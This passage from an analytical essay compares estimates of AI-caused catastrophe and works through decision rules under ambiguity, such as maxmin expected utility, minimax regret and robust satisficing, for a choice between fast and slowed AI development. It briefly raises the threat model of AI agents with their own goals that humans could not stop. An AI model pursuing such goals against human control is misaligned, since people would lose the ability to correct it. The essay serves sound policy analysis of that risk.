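| Saeri and colleagues' experts, 2025 (mean) | Dangerous capabilities lead to over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 (median) | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people | 2050 | 2% |
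| Four AI models, 2026 (median) | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death | No date | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Within three years | 70% |

Irving adds that he is "not claiming precision". Harford also quotes the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

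### Different events under one name

This spread exists partly because people are estimating different things. The institute's panel considered the death of a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, which is hundreds of times the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues set as a threshold. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish catastrophes, from which humanity could recover, from existential disasters, from which it never could. On their definition, a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be existential even if few people died, while a war that killed a billion might not be.

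Figures also change as people repeat them. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restates this as "by 2030". The Forecasting Research Institute says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of human extinction at 25%. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong" at 10–25%, and a civilization might survive such an outcome.

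Estimates still differ when the definitions match. For the death of at least a tenth of humanity because of AI by 2050, the panel's median expert gives a 2% chance, and the four AI models' estimates range from 1.5% to 7.5%. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and that would also count as this event, so Hubinger's estimate for it must be above 10% too. Informed people's estimates for the same event therefore differ at least fivefold. Irving's figure has no date, but he thinks people's actions in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, so his estimate is probably even further from the panel's.

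The panel's forecasts also depend on the pace of progress. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of this catastrophe by 2050 at 1%. If AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figure is 5%. Forecasters did say that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but the difference of four percentage points is not an estimate of the benefit of slowing AI, because the panel's scenarios don't distinguish between reasons for slow progress. The technology might turn out to be hard, or governments might hold back systems that companies know how to build, and the second world could be safer or more dangerous than the first.

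### Why the estimates are hard to ground

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of one, and smaller accidents are a poor substitute. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that a trend fitted to the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. That trend would also describe today's systems, while the worry is about later ones.

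Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth without relying on past impacts, because everyone accepts the physics of its orbit. No theory of advanced AI is that widely accepted. Field's two clusters are in effect two theories, and the estimates that follow from each look absurd to people who hold the other. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the habit of treating it like a separate species. Someone who accepts that comparison will look for dangers in how people use the technology, while someone who expects systems with goals of their own will ask whether anyone could still stop those systems.

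Forecasters' track records might help where theory fails. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, and AI experts did better. This is some reason to distrust the lowest estimates of the chance of catastrophe, since the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks that rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely. But a forecaster can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it kills people. Similarly, AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still need to learn how far that success carries over to unusual ones.

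No one can score a forecast of extinction by setting a deadline and waiting. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from forecasts of smaller ones, which people can check. We would learn more if large disasters were scaled-up versions of small ones, but that is one of the things in dispute.

An estimate based on little evidence should be easier to change than one based on known odds, such as the chance of rolling a six. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but this exaggerates the effect, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate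 and nobody lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend, and changing one's mind after hearing an argument is not a fault.

An AI catastrophe therefore looks like a case of ambiguity. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the uncertainty is worse than ambiguity, because nobody can list all the events that might go wrong. This is true of the routes to a catastrophe, but less true of the catastrophe itself. Either AI will have caused the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050 or it won't, and those two outcomes cover every possibility, including a disaster that comes by a route nobody imagined. A life insurer can likewise estimate the chance that a customer will die this year without listing every possible cause. Rules for ambiguity can therefore apply to the question of whether a catastrophe will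 happen. But a government that wants to know which safeguard would help needs a list of the routes, so it faces deep uncertainty.

### Should governments ignore the estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that waiting for concrete evidence may mean waiting too long. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that governments do not worry much about alien invasions. In their view, putting a probability on an AI catastrophe presents speculation as measurement. Narayanan does not object to forecasting itself. He co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The panel's first forecasts included AI's share of US electricity use by 2030, which can be checked against the actual figure.

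An episode of the podcast *Doom Debates* (2024) accused the two of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the view that a rational person's beliefs come in degrees that obey the laws of probability. A Bayesian will say that a government's choice implies a probability even if the government refuses to state one. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, slowing AI would be a loss of 35, and, unrealistically, slowing AI would remove the danger completely. If the chance of a catastrophe is p, going ahead has an expected loss of 100p, which is less than 35 only if p is below 35%. A government that goes ahead is therefore acting as if p were below 35%, so it might as well say so and let others criticise the figure.

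This is a good argument against treating a refusal to estimate the probability as neutral. Anyone who thinks the estimates are worthless isn't entitled to conclude that the danger is small or that restrictions are unnecessary. But the argument proves less than Bayesians want, because one decision shows only whether a government is acting as if the probability is above or below 35%, and a series of decisions may not fit any probability, like the choices people usually make between Ellsberg's urns. A Bayesian can call those choices a mistake, but that criticism rests on Savage's axioms, not on the fact that everyone has to decide.

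There are also practical reasons to state probabilities. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends doing so even for rare and unique events, partly because it lets people track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Such tracking works for progress, which people can observe, but not for extinction. Stating figures for extinction still lets two people see that they disagree, whereas both might call it "a serious risk".

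Even when a decision seems to need no estimate of the total risk, that risk limits how much any action can reduce it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does not know how worried to be, but reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, 2026). The calculation multiplies 0.001 by about 8 billion people and does not use the total risk. However, if the total risk were 0.05%, nobody could reduce it by 0.1 percentage points.

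### One average or a range?

A government could accept a range of probabilities with limits at both ends, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty, rather than trust a single figure or ignore them all. It would then have to decide whether to average the estimates of experts who disagree into one probability or include them all in its set of priors.

Averaging the estimates can lead to a different policy from keeping both. Take the earlier optimist and pessimist, at 10% and 50%, and keep the costs of 100 for a catastrophe and 35 for slowing AI. The two estimates average 30%, so going ahead has an expected cost of 30, which is less than the cost of slowing. If the government keeps both estimates, the expected cost of going ahead ranges from 10 to 50, so neither option is better on both estimates. Maxmin expected utility, the worst-case rule, then favours slowing, because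 35 is less than 50.

Averaging estimates works well when people are measuring the same thing and their errors are independent. If twenty passers-by guess the height of a tower, the high guesses tend to cancel the low ones. Averaging is harder to defend when experts hold different theories. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if AI remains a controllable tool and 50% if it becomes an uncontrollable agent. The average, about 25%, matches neither theory, and it can be the right figure to act on only for someone who thinks the two theories are equally likely. If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 20% to 80% for the agent theory, the overall chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from about 10% to about 40%.

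Even people who want one number disagree about how to calculate it. The 2023 researchers' estimates had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a policy worth adopting only if the risk is above 10% would be justified using the mean but not the median. Comments on the essay *Dissolving AI Risk* include a dispute over whether to use the simple mean of the probabilities or the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. For estimates of 0.1% and 50%, the simple mean is about 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 3%. The choice of method matters most when experts' estimates are far apart.

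Keeping every estimate produces a range that rules out almost nothing. Field cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A worst-case rule applied to that range would let the most pessimistic expert set policy for everyone. But to be included in the set of priors, an estimate needs an argument that survives criticism, not just an expert who holds it.

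This suggests that how to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Where experts have different events in mind, they should restate their estimates for the same event. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method partly to clear up such misunderstandings. In this method, experts see one another's anonymous reasons and can revise their answers. Where experts use the same theory but guess differently, averaging their estimates is reasonable. A dispute like the one between Field's clusters should widen the range, at least until someone finds evidence that ought to move both sides.

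Estimates can agree closely even when the true odds are unknown. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models' estimates aren't independent, because the models were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, including published polls of experts. Their agreement probably reflects an average of what people have already written.

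### Stories for underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues want to improve the estimates instead of arguing over how to combine them. They begin with a practice from terrorism insurance. For a 2024 exercise, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb went off at a particular corner in Atlanta and spread a stated amount of radioactive caesium downwind. No such attack has ever happened, but the details let each insurer look up which buildings and workers it covers in the affected area.

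*Dark Speculation* proposes doing this repeatedly for AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, setting out who does what, in what order, and which actions would have prevented it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also follow real incidents and revise their estimates of those.
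4. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk, publishes it with the story, and writes another story.

Each round adds an event that had not been imagined before, to counter the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to stay independent, and they expect the process to restrain pessimism as well as complacency. That seems right, because a vivid story is easy to believe, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. An underwriter has to estimate how often all the steps would occur together.

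In the simplest version of their model, the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss from each. If underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-assisted attack on a power grid to happen once in 500 years and cost $200 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year. A regulator can compare that figure with the price of a safeguard.

The terrorism exercise is a better precedent for estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe than its probability. Insurers in that exercise mainly estimated what the bomb would cost them, which they can work out from records of property and wages. They have no comparable records of how often AI systems help someone disable a power grid. If one underwriter expects this once in 100 years and another once in 2,000, the expected loss is $2 billion a year or $100 million, so the estimates again differ widely. The method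 is least suited to extinction, because there would be no claims to pay and no records to learn from afterward.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "cannot eliminate deep ambiguity". It may produce better estimates for the scenarios people have thought of, but even after working through a hundred of them, people would not know how many they had missed, or whether the worst was among those missed.

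## What do the decision rules for unknown odds say about fast and slow AI?

A government that keeps a range of probabilities, instead of averaging the experts' estimates into one figure, needs a rule for using that range to choose a policy. Theorists have proposed many such rules, and their differences are easiest to see in a single example. It should be more realistic than the earlier one, in which slowing AI removed the danger completely.

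### A choice between fast and slow

Suppose a government can let AI develop fast or slow it down. Success soon is worth 100. Success later is worth 80, because people wait longer for the benefits. A catastrophe is worth −1,000, and a world that never builds advanced AI is worth 0. If AI develops fast, the chance of a catastrophe is p, and slowing it down halves that chance. The evidence is consistent with every value of p from 0.1% to 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and changing them would change some of the answers below.

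The expected utilities are

fast: 100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

slow: 80 × (1 − p/2) − 1,000 × p/2 = 80 − 540p.

| Chance of catastrophe if fast (p) | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.9 | 79.5 |
| 2.55% (middle of the range) | 72.0 | 66.2 |
| About 3.6% (break-even) | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| 5% | 45.0 | 53.0 |

Fast AI is better when p is below 3.6%, and slow AI is better when p is above that. The range includes values on both sides of 3.6%, so the government faces the same kind of choice as the mountaineer.

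According to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025), almost all decision theorists agree that a chooser should discard any option that another option beats in some cases and at least equals in all the rest. That rule doesn't help us choose between fast and slow AI, and theorists disagree about how to choose among the options that remain. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting."

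A follower of Savage would settle on one value of p. If she picks the middle of the range, she chooses fast AI, which scores 72 against 66 for slow AI. The other rules are for people who don't think the evidence justifies picking a single value.

### Judging each option by its worst case

The simplest of these rules is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in 1950. It looks at the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the utility of option a in state s, maximin picks the option with the highest value of

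min over s of u(a, s).

Maximin doesn't help in choosing between fast and slow AI. Either policy could end in catastrophe, so both have a worst outcome of −1,000 and the rule ranks them equally. Because maximin ignores probabilities, halving the chance of catastrophe under one policy would not change the ranking.

Suppose the options also include a permanent ban on advanced AI, which is worth 0 whatever happens. Maximin picks the ban, even if the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Few people would accept that choice, and the philosopher John Rawls, maximin's best-known defender, recommended the rule only under special conditions.

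Maxmin expected utility, the rule that kept the mountaineer in the valley, is much less extreme, because it looks for the worst prior instead of the worst outcome. If C is the set of priors and EU_P(a) is the expected utility of option a under prior P, it picks the option with the highest value of

min over P in C of EU_P(a).

Both policies do worst when p is 5%, where slow is worth 53 and fast is worth 45, so the rule picks slow. It ranks the permanent ban last, at 0. When the set contains a single prior, the rule is the same as expected utility. When it contains every possible prior, Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, notes that it becomes maximin again. (In this example every possible prior would include some on which slowing AI doesn't reduce the danger.)

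The best-known defence of the rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), published in a journal in 1989. They did for sets of priors what Savage had done for single probabilities, by listing axioms about preferences and proving that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if she followed the rule. Most of the axioms are familiar from expected utility theory. For example, if one option is at least as good as another in every state, she should like it at least as much. Two of the axioms distinguish the rule from expected utility theory.

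Uncertainty aversion is the axiom that a person who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one alone. For example, tossing Raiffa's coin to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black is a hedge that removes the ambiguity.

Certainty independence is a weaker version of an axiom of expected utility theory. Under the original axiom, if a person prefers one option to another, she should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third option. This is hard to accept when the third option can hedge one of the others. Suppose someone would rather bet on red from an urn with 49 red balls in 100 than on red from the unknown urn. She then learns that a coin toss may replace her bet, whichever it is, with a bet on black from the unknown urn. If she chose the urn with 49 red balls, her overall chance of winning could now be as low as 24.5%.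 If she chose the unknown urn, it is exactly 50%, so she has a good reason to switch. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require her preference to stay the same after mixing only when the third option is worth the same in every state, since such an option can't hedge anything.

The theorem derives the set of priors from a person's preferences, as Savage's derives a single probability, so it doesn't show which priors the evidence leaves open. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) point out in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* that a wide set may mean that she knows little, but may also mean that she is very cautious. In an argument about AI, an opponent will want to know which it is. If a government's range goes up to 5%, someone should be able to explain why the evidence doesn't rule out 5%, without mentioning how frightening 5% would be.

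A related difficulty is that the range has a sharp edge. A prior just inside it can decide everything, and a prior just outside it counts for nothing. Bariletto and colleagues describe a more general rule, called variational preferences, that lets every prior in but adds a penalty c(P) to the implausible ones:

min over all P of [EU_P(a) + c(P)].

The earlier discussion had trouble placing the 99% estimate, at which fast AI is worth −989. If the penalty is zero up to 5% and then rises steadily to 1,100 at 99%, the value of fast AI at 99% becomes 111 after the penalty is added. This is well above its value of 45 at 5%, so the 5% estimate still sets the minimum. Penalties handle extreme opinions more gracefully than a rule that either includes or excludes them. However, someone has to choose the penalties, and a penalty of 1,100 is no easier to justify than a cut-off of 5%.

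In this example, both policies look worst at the same value of p, so a government that follows maxmin expected utility chooses exactly as if it were certain that p is 5%. A critic who sees the government choose slow AI therefore can't tell whether it is averse to ambiguity or simply pessimistic. With Ellsberg's urns, by contrast, a bet on red and a bet on black look worst under opposite assumptions, and no single probability fits the choices people usually make.

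### Giving the best case some weight

Nothing about a range of priors forces anyone to look only at its worst member. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that people weigh the worst case against the best. The version for sets of priors, called alpha-maxmin, gives each option the value

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures pessimism. At α = 1 this is maxmin expected utility.

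Fast AI has expected utilities from 45 to 98.9, and slow AI from 53 to 79.5. Their values are therefore

fast: 98.9 − 53.9α

slow: 79.5 − 26.5α.

Slow is better only if α is above about 0.71, which means giving the worst case well over twice the weight of the best. A government that weights the two equally picks fast by 72 to 66, the same scores as at the middle of the range. So on these numbers, moderate pessimism isn't enough to justify slowing AI.

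The rule does not fix the value of α, but Bardier and colleagues provide a constraint. Their standard requires a preferred option to have both the better best case and the better worst case, so fast and slow AI are not comparable. If this partial ranking is extended to a complete one that meets some further conditions, the complete ranking has the alpha-maxmin form, with the same α for every choice. A government that uses 0.9 for AI should therefore also use 0.9 for new medicines and nuclear power. We could check whether it really is that pessimistic by looking at its record on other poorly understood dangers.

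Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that both of these rules give extreme priors too much influence. If two policies did equally well at the ends of the range but one did much better in between, a rule based only on the ends would rank them equally. A tiny advantage at one end could then tip the choice toward the policy that is worse almost everywhere else. The objection has little force in the AI example, where expected utility changes in a straight line as p rises, so its values at the ends determine those in between. It would matter if, say, a policy worked well only against moderate dangers.

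### Weighing the priors

A government might not think that all the values of p in its range are equally credible. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the chooser give each prior P a weight μ(P), where the weights add up to 1. The value of option a is

Σ μ(P) × φ(EU_P(a)),

where φ is a function that expresses the chooser's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, then an improvement from 45 to 55 matters more to her than an improvement from 90 to 100, and she dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot between priors.

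Suppose the government considers only the two ends of the range and gives each a weight of one half. It then compares an even gamble between 98.9 and 45 for fast AI with an even gamble between 79.5 and 53 for slow AI. One form of φ that Klibanoff and colleagues derive is −(1/k) × e^(−kx), where a higher k means more aversion to ambiguity. The table gives the certain value that would be exactly as good as each policy.

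| Aversion to ambiguity (k) | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0 | 66.2 |
| 0.01 | 68.4 | 65.4 |
| 0.03 | 62.1 | 63.7 |
| 0.1 | 51.9 | 59.2 |
| Unlimited | 45.0 | 53.0 |

The top row is expected utility at the middle of the range, and the bottom row is maxmin expected utility. The government switches from fast to slow when k is about 0.022, which is a strong aversion to ambiguity. Someone that averse who faced two equally weighted priors, one giving an expected utility of 0 and the other 100, would value the option at only 27.

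The main attraction of the smooth model is that it separates what people believe from how they feel about ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues object that maxmin expected utility mixes the two, since a wide set of priors can reflect either. In the smooth model, two people can agree on every weight and still differ over φ, which represents their attitude to ambiguity. This would help in debates about AI, where people often accuse each other of getting the facts wrong when their disagreement may come from temperament.

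The drawback of this rule is that the government must assign a weight to every prior. If it can do that, it could also use the weights to calculate one overall probability. Equal weights on 0.1% and 5% give 2.55%, and at that probability Savage's rule favours fast AI. Klibanoff and colleagues deliberately leave out this step. They give the example of a manager who hears different estimates from several experts and has some opinion of how credible each expert is. They suggest that this opinion is much flimsier than the known odds of a lottery, so the manager may reasonably treat it with more caution.

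Readers who thought that Halevy's subjects were making an arithmetical error will say that the smooth model only expresses that error as a formula. I think the manager has a better excuse than those subjects, who knew all the odds. But it is strange for the manager to calculate with the weights while being too unsure of them to multiply them by the odds and get a single overall probability.

A later defence of the model also fits AI badly. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the model from axioms and concentrate on a case in which the chooser believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. That is a natural assumption about an unfamiliar coin, which someone can toss a thousand times, but nobody can repeat the development of advanced AI that often to count the catastrophes.

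### Minimising regret

Savage disliked the pessimism of Wald's maximin. In a 1951 review of Wald's book, he suggested comparing each option with the best that the chooser could have done. This became the minimax regret rule. The regret of an option under a prior is the amount by which it falls short of the best option under that prior, and the rule picks the option with the lowest value of

max over P in C of [max over b of EU_P(b) − EU_P(a)].

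If the government chooses fast and p is really 5%, it loses 53 − 45 = 8 compared with slow. If it chooses slow and p is really 0.1%, it loses 98.9 − 79.5, or about 19. The rule picks fast, because 8 is smaller than 19.

So two rules known for caution give opposite answers. Maxmin expected utility depends only on what happens if the danger is high, whereas minimax regret also depends on what the world loses by delaying if the danger is low. Whenever there are two options and the gap between them changes linearly with p, minimax regret gives the same answer as expected utility at the middle of the range. Using it here is therefore equivalent to setting p at 2.55%, even for someone who chose it as a cautious alternative to picking a number.

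The calculation treats each value of p as a separate possibility. Dominitz and Manski warn that the choice can change markedly with the list of possibilities a chooser starts from, and here it does. Suppose the government lists outcomes instead. Both policies might end well, both might end in catastrophe, or fast AI might end in a catastrophe that slowing would have prevented. If both end well, choosing slow costs 20. If only fast AI ends in catastrophe, choosing fast costs 80 + 1,000 = 1,080. Minimax regret now picks slow by an enormous margin. It would do so even if p were one in a billion, since this version ignores probabilities altogether. (The list leaves out catastrophes that only a delay would cause.)

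There is another problem, which is that an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose that governments could halt AI until it was entirely safe, and that this was worth 70 whatever the value of p. The largest regrets become:

| Option | Regret if p is 0.1% | Regret if p is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Slow | 19 | 17 | 19 |
| Halt | 29 | 0 | 29 |

The rule now picks slow, so adding the halt as an option moves the government from fast to slow even though it rejects the halt. A defender can correctly reply that the halt shows how much there was to lose by going fast if p is high. But nothing about fast or slow AI has changed, and the government would have to admit that its preference between them depends on which other proposals are being considered.

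### Keeping every option that might be best

All of the rules so far try to name a winner. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more modest rule, called E-admissibility, that only removes options. An option survives if it is best under at least one prior in the set. In symbols, option a is E-admissible if

there is a P in C such that EU_P(a) ≥ EU_P(b) for every option b.

Fast is best when p is 1%, and slow is best when p is 5%, so the rule allows a government to choose either. This fits the earlier conclusion that people with the same evidence may reasonably disagree, but it also means that a government can't use the rule to decide between fast and slow.

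Mogensen and Thorstad think E-admissibility is too permissive, because it permits a policy that is best under a single prior even if it would be terrible under all the others. They mention a stricter alternative that permits an option only if it is best under every prior. Under that rule, the government is permitted neither fast nor slow AI, so the rule doesn't help it choose between them either.

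More surprisingly, E-admissibility is sometimes too strict. With the halt available, fast is best when p is below about 2.7% and the halt is best above that. Slow is never best, so the rule forbids it. Yet minimax regret picks slow from the same three options, because slow is never far behind the best one. Stewart gives an abstract example of the same kind, in which a compromise ranks second on two rival ways of evaluating the options and is therefore inadmissible. I don't see why it should be irrational for a government that doesn't know p to choose a policy that is tolerable either way, though Levi's side can say that for any value of p, the government could have done better than the compromise. A looser rule rejects an option only if some particular alternative beats it under every prior. That rule would permit slow, since fast does worse than slow when p is 5%, and the halt does worse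 than slow when p is 0.1%.

Stewart, who mentions slowing AI research as a case of severe uncertainty, discusses a way to get a definite answer. The chooser first discards the options that are not E-admissible, then applies maxmin expected utility to the rest. With two options this picks slow, and with three it picks the halt. Caution works as a tie-breaker here, because a policy's worst case matters only if the policy is best on some acceptable view of the odds. Someone who already thinks in terms of expected utility may find that easier to accept than maxmin expected utility alone. In the choice between fast and slow, though, the procedure gives the same result as maxmin and is open to the same objection, that it relies on the most pessimistic prior.

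### Being good enough across the range

People who work on deep uncertainty often recommend something different again. Robust satisficing, as Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it, starts by asking what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. With a set of priors and a threshold t, the rule picks the option with the largest

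share of the priors P in C for which EU_P(a) ≥ t.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe how David Robalino and RAND's Robert Lempert applied this kind of thinking to climate policy in 2000. They built a computer model of how people choose energy technologies and ran it with 1,611 sets of plausible assumptions. For each set, they measured how far a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and the two together fell short of the best of the three. Using both could do better than the tax alone when people's preferences varied and the technologies either offered large increasing returns to scale or could teach people a lot about them through adoption. The method thus gave policymakers a list of conditions to investigate as well as a comparison of policies.

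The rule's choice between fast and slow AI depends on the threshold. If an expected utility of 50 is good enough, the rule picks slow, because slow reaches 50 at every value of p in the range, while fast reaches it only when p is below about 4.5%. If the threshold is 70, the rule picks fast, which reaches it when p is below 2.7%, while slow reaches it only when p is below 1.9%. The rule switches from slow to fast at a threshold of about 61. At a threshold of 45 or less, both policies are good enough at every value of p in the range, so the rule doesn't favor either. Somebody who mainly wants to avoid terrible prospects will set a low threshold and end up with slow AI, while somebody who is ambitious for AI's benefits will set a high one and end up with fast AI.

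RAND's researchers usually define "good enough" by regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best available one. If a policy must come within 5 of the best, fast qualifies on 89% of the range and slow on 47%, so fast is the choice under this rule. Mogensen and Thorstad argue for a fixed threshold instead, partly because whether an outcome is a catastrophe doesn't depend on what else was available. If the Earth were about to become uninhabitable and nobody could prevent it, no policy would involve any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

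Their other argument comes from voting theory. Suppose each prior votes for the option it ranks best, and the range runs up to 10%. Slow gets 65% of the votes and fast gets 35%. If slow is divided into two nearly identical policies, one relying on licences and the other on a treaty, and each is slightly better on half of slow's part of the range, they get about 32% each and fast wins. This kind of split does no harm if each prior can instead approve of every option that reaches a fixed threshold. That is a real advantage, because any policy can come in dozens of versions.

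To say that slow gets 65% of the votes, we have to count each stretch of the range equally, which looks very much like assigning probabilities to the priors. But people turn to robust satisficing because they think they can't assign probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. If the members of the set aren't rival candidates for the one true probability, then a measure of how many there are isn't a probability that any of them is true. They are not sure how persuasive this is, and they point out that people in the field often speak of probabilities as "unknown", as if there were a true one to find.

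With a fixed threshold, the fast and slow policies are each good enough from the bottom of the range up to some cut-off. The policy with the higher cut-off is good enough wherever the other one is, and in some further cases, so it ranks higher however we measure the range.

### How much the range and the utilities matter

Small changes to the inputs can matter more than the choice of rule, although theorists focus mostly on the rule. The table shows the choice under each rule for the original example and for versions that change either the upper end of the range or the value assigned to a catastrophe.

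| Rule | Original example | Range ends at 3% | Range ends at 10% | Catastrophe worth −500 | Catastrophe worth −2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the middle of the range | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Maxmin expected utility | Slow | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Minimax regret | Fast | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| E-admissibility | Either | Fast | Either | Fast | Either |
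| Robust satisficing (threshold of 50) | Slow | Either | Slow | Either | Slow |

A government that looks only at the worst prior still chooses fast, by 67 to 64, if the range ends at 3%. If the range ends at 10%, even a government that uses the middle of the range chooses slow. Informed people's estimates differ so widely that reasonable governments could easily end up with either range. Dominitz and Manski suggest that intelligence lies largely in choosing a realistic list of possibilities, one that neither assumes more than the evidence supports nor discards credible evidence. They concede that the problem then becomes deciding what counts as "realistic" and "credible".

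The value assigned to a catastrophe has a similar effect. With the original range, maxmin expected utility and expected utility at the middle of the range give different answers only if that value is between −680 and about −1,450. People's views of how bad a catastrophe would be differ by far more than that. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might well put extinction below −40,000. Slow is then better at every p in the range, and every rule that compares expected utilities under the priors ranks it at least as high as fast.

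The assumption that slowing AI halves the danger matters just as much. If the evidence doesn't rule out that slowing has no effect on the danger, then in the worst case slow is worth only 80 − 1,080 × 0.05 = 26, and fast is the choice under maxmin expected utility. On these numbers, slow is the cautious choice only if the government is sure that slowing would cut the danger by at least about 35%. This is a demanding condition, and it doesn't account for any dangers that delay itself might bring.

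Many people can ignore the choice between these rules. With these numbers, anyone who puts p above 3.6% should prefer slow AI on expected utility alone. At a p of 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, slow AI comes out ahead by 53 to 45. At 2%, the median on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, fast AI comes out ahead by 78 to 69. (The comparison is rough because the two groups estimated different events and neither was asked to assume fast development.) Hubinger's estimate of over 10% and Irving's of about 50% favour slow AI by a wide margin. Ambiguity aversion can change someone's preference from fast to slow AI only if their best guess is below 3.6% and their range extends above it.

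## Does the precautionary principle apply to AI, and is it consistent?

Governments that restrict an activity before anyone has proved it dangerous usually cite the precautionary principle, not maxmin expected utility. The principle appears in many environmental treaties and in European Union law. Part of its appeal comes from past mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators often disregarded because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease. By the time scientists had the proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

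The lawyers Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They argue that this duty applies if the chance of extinction is unclear and the harm irreversible, even if the chance is not high. However, a duty to regulate AI does not necessarily require states to slow it, and how much the principle demands depends on its wording.

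### Weak and strong versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This doesn't prescribe any particular action, so a government could study AI, conclude that slowing it would not be cost-effective, and comply with the declaration by leaving AI alone.

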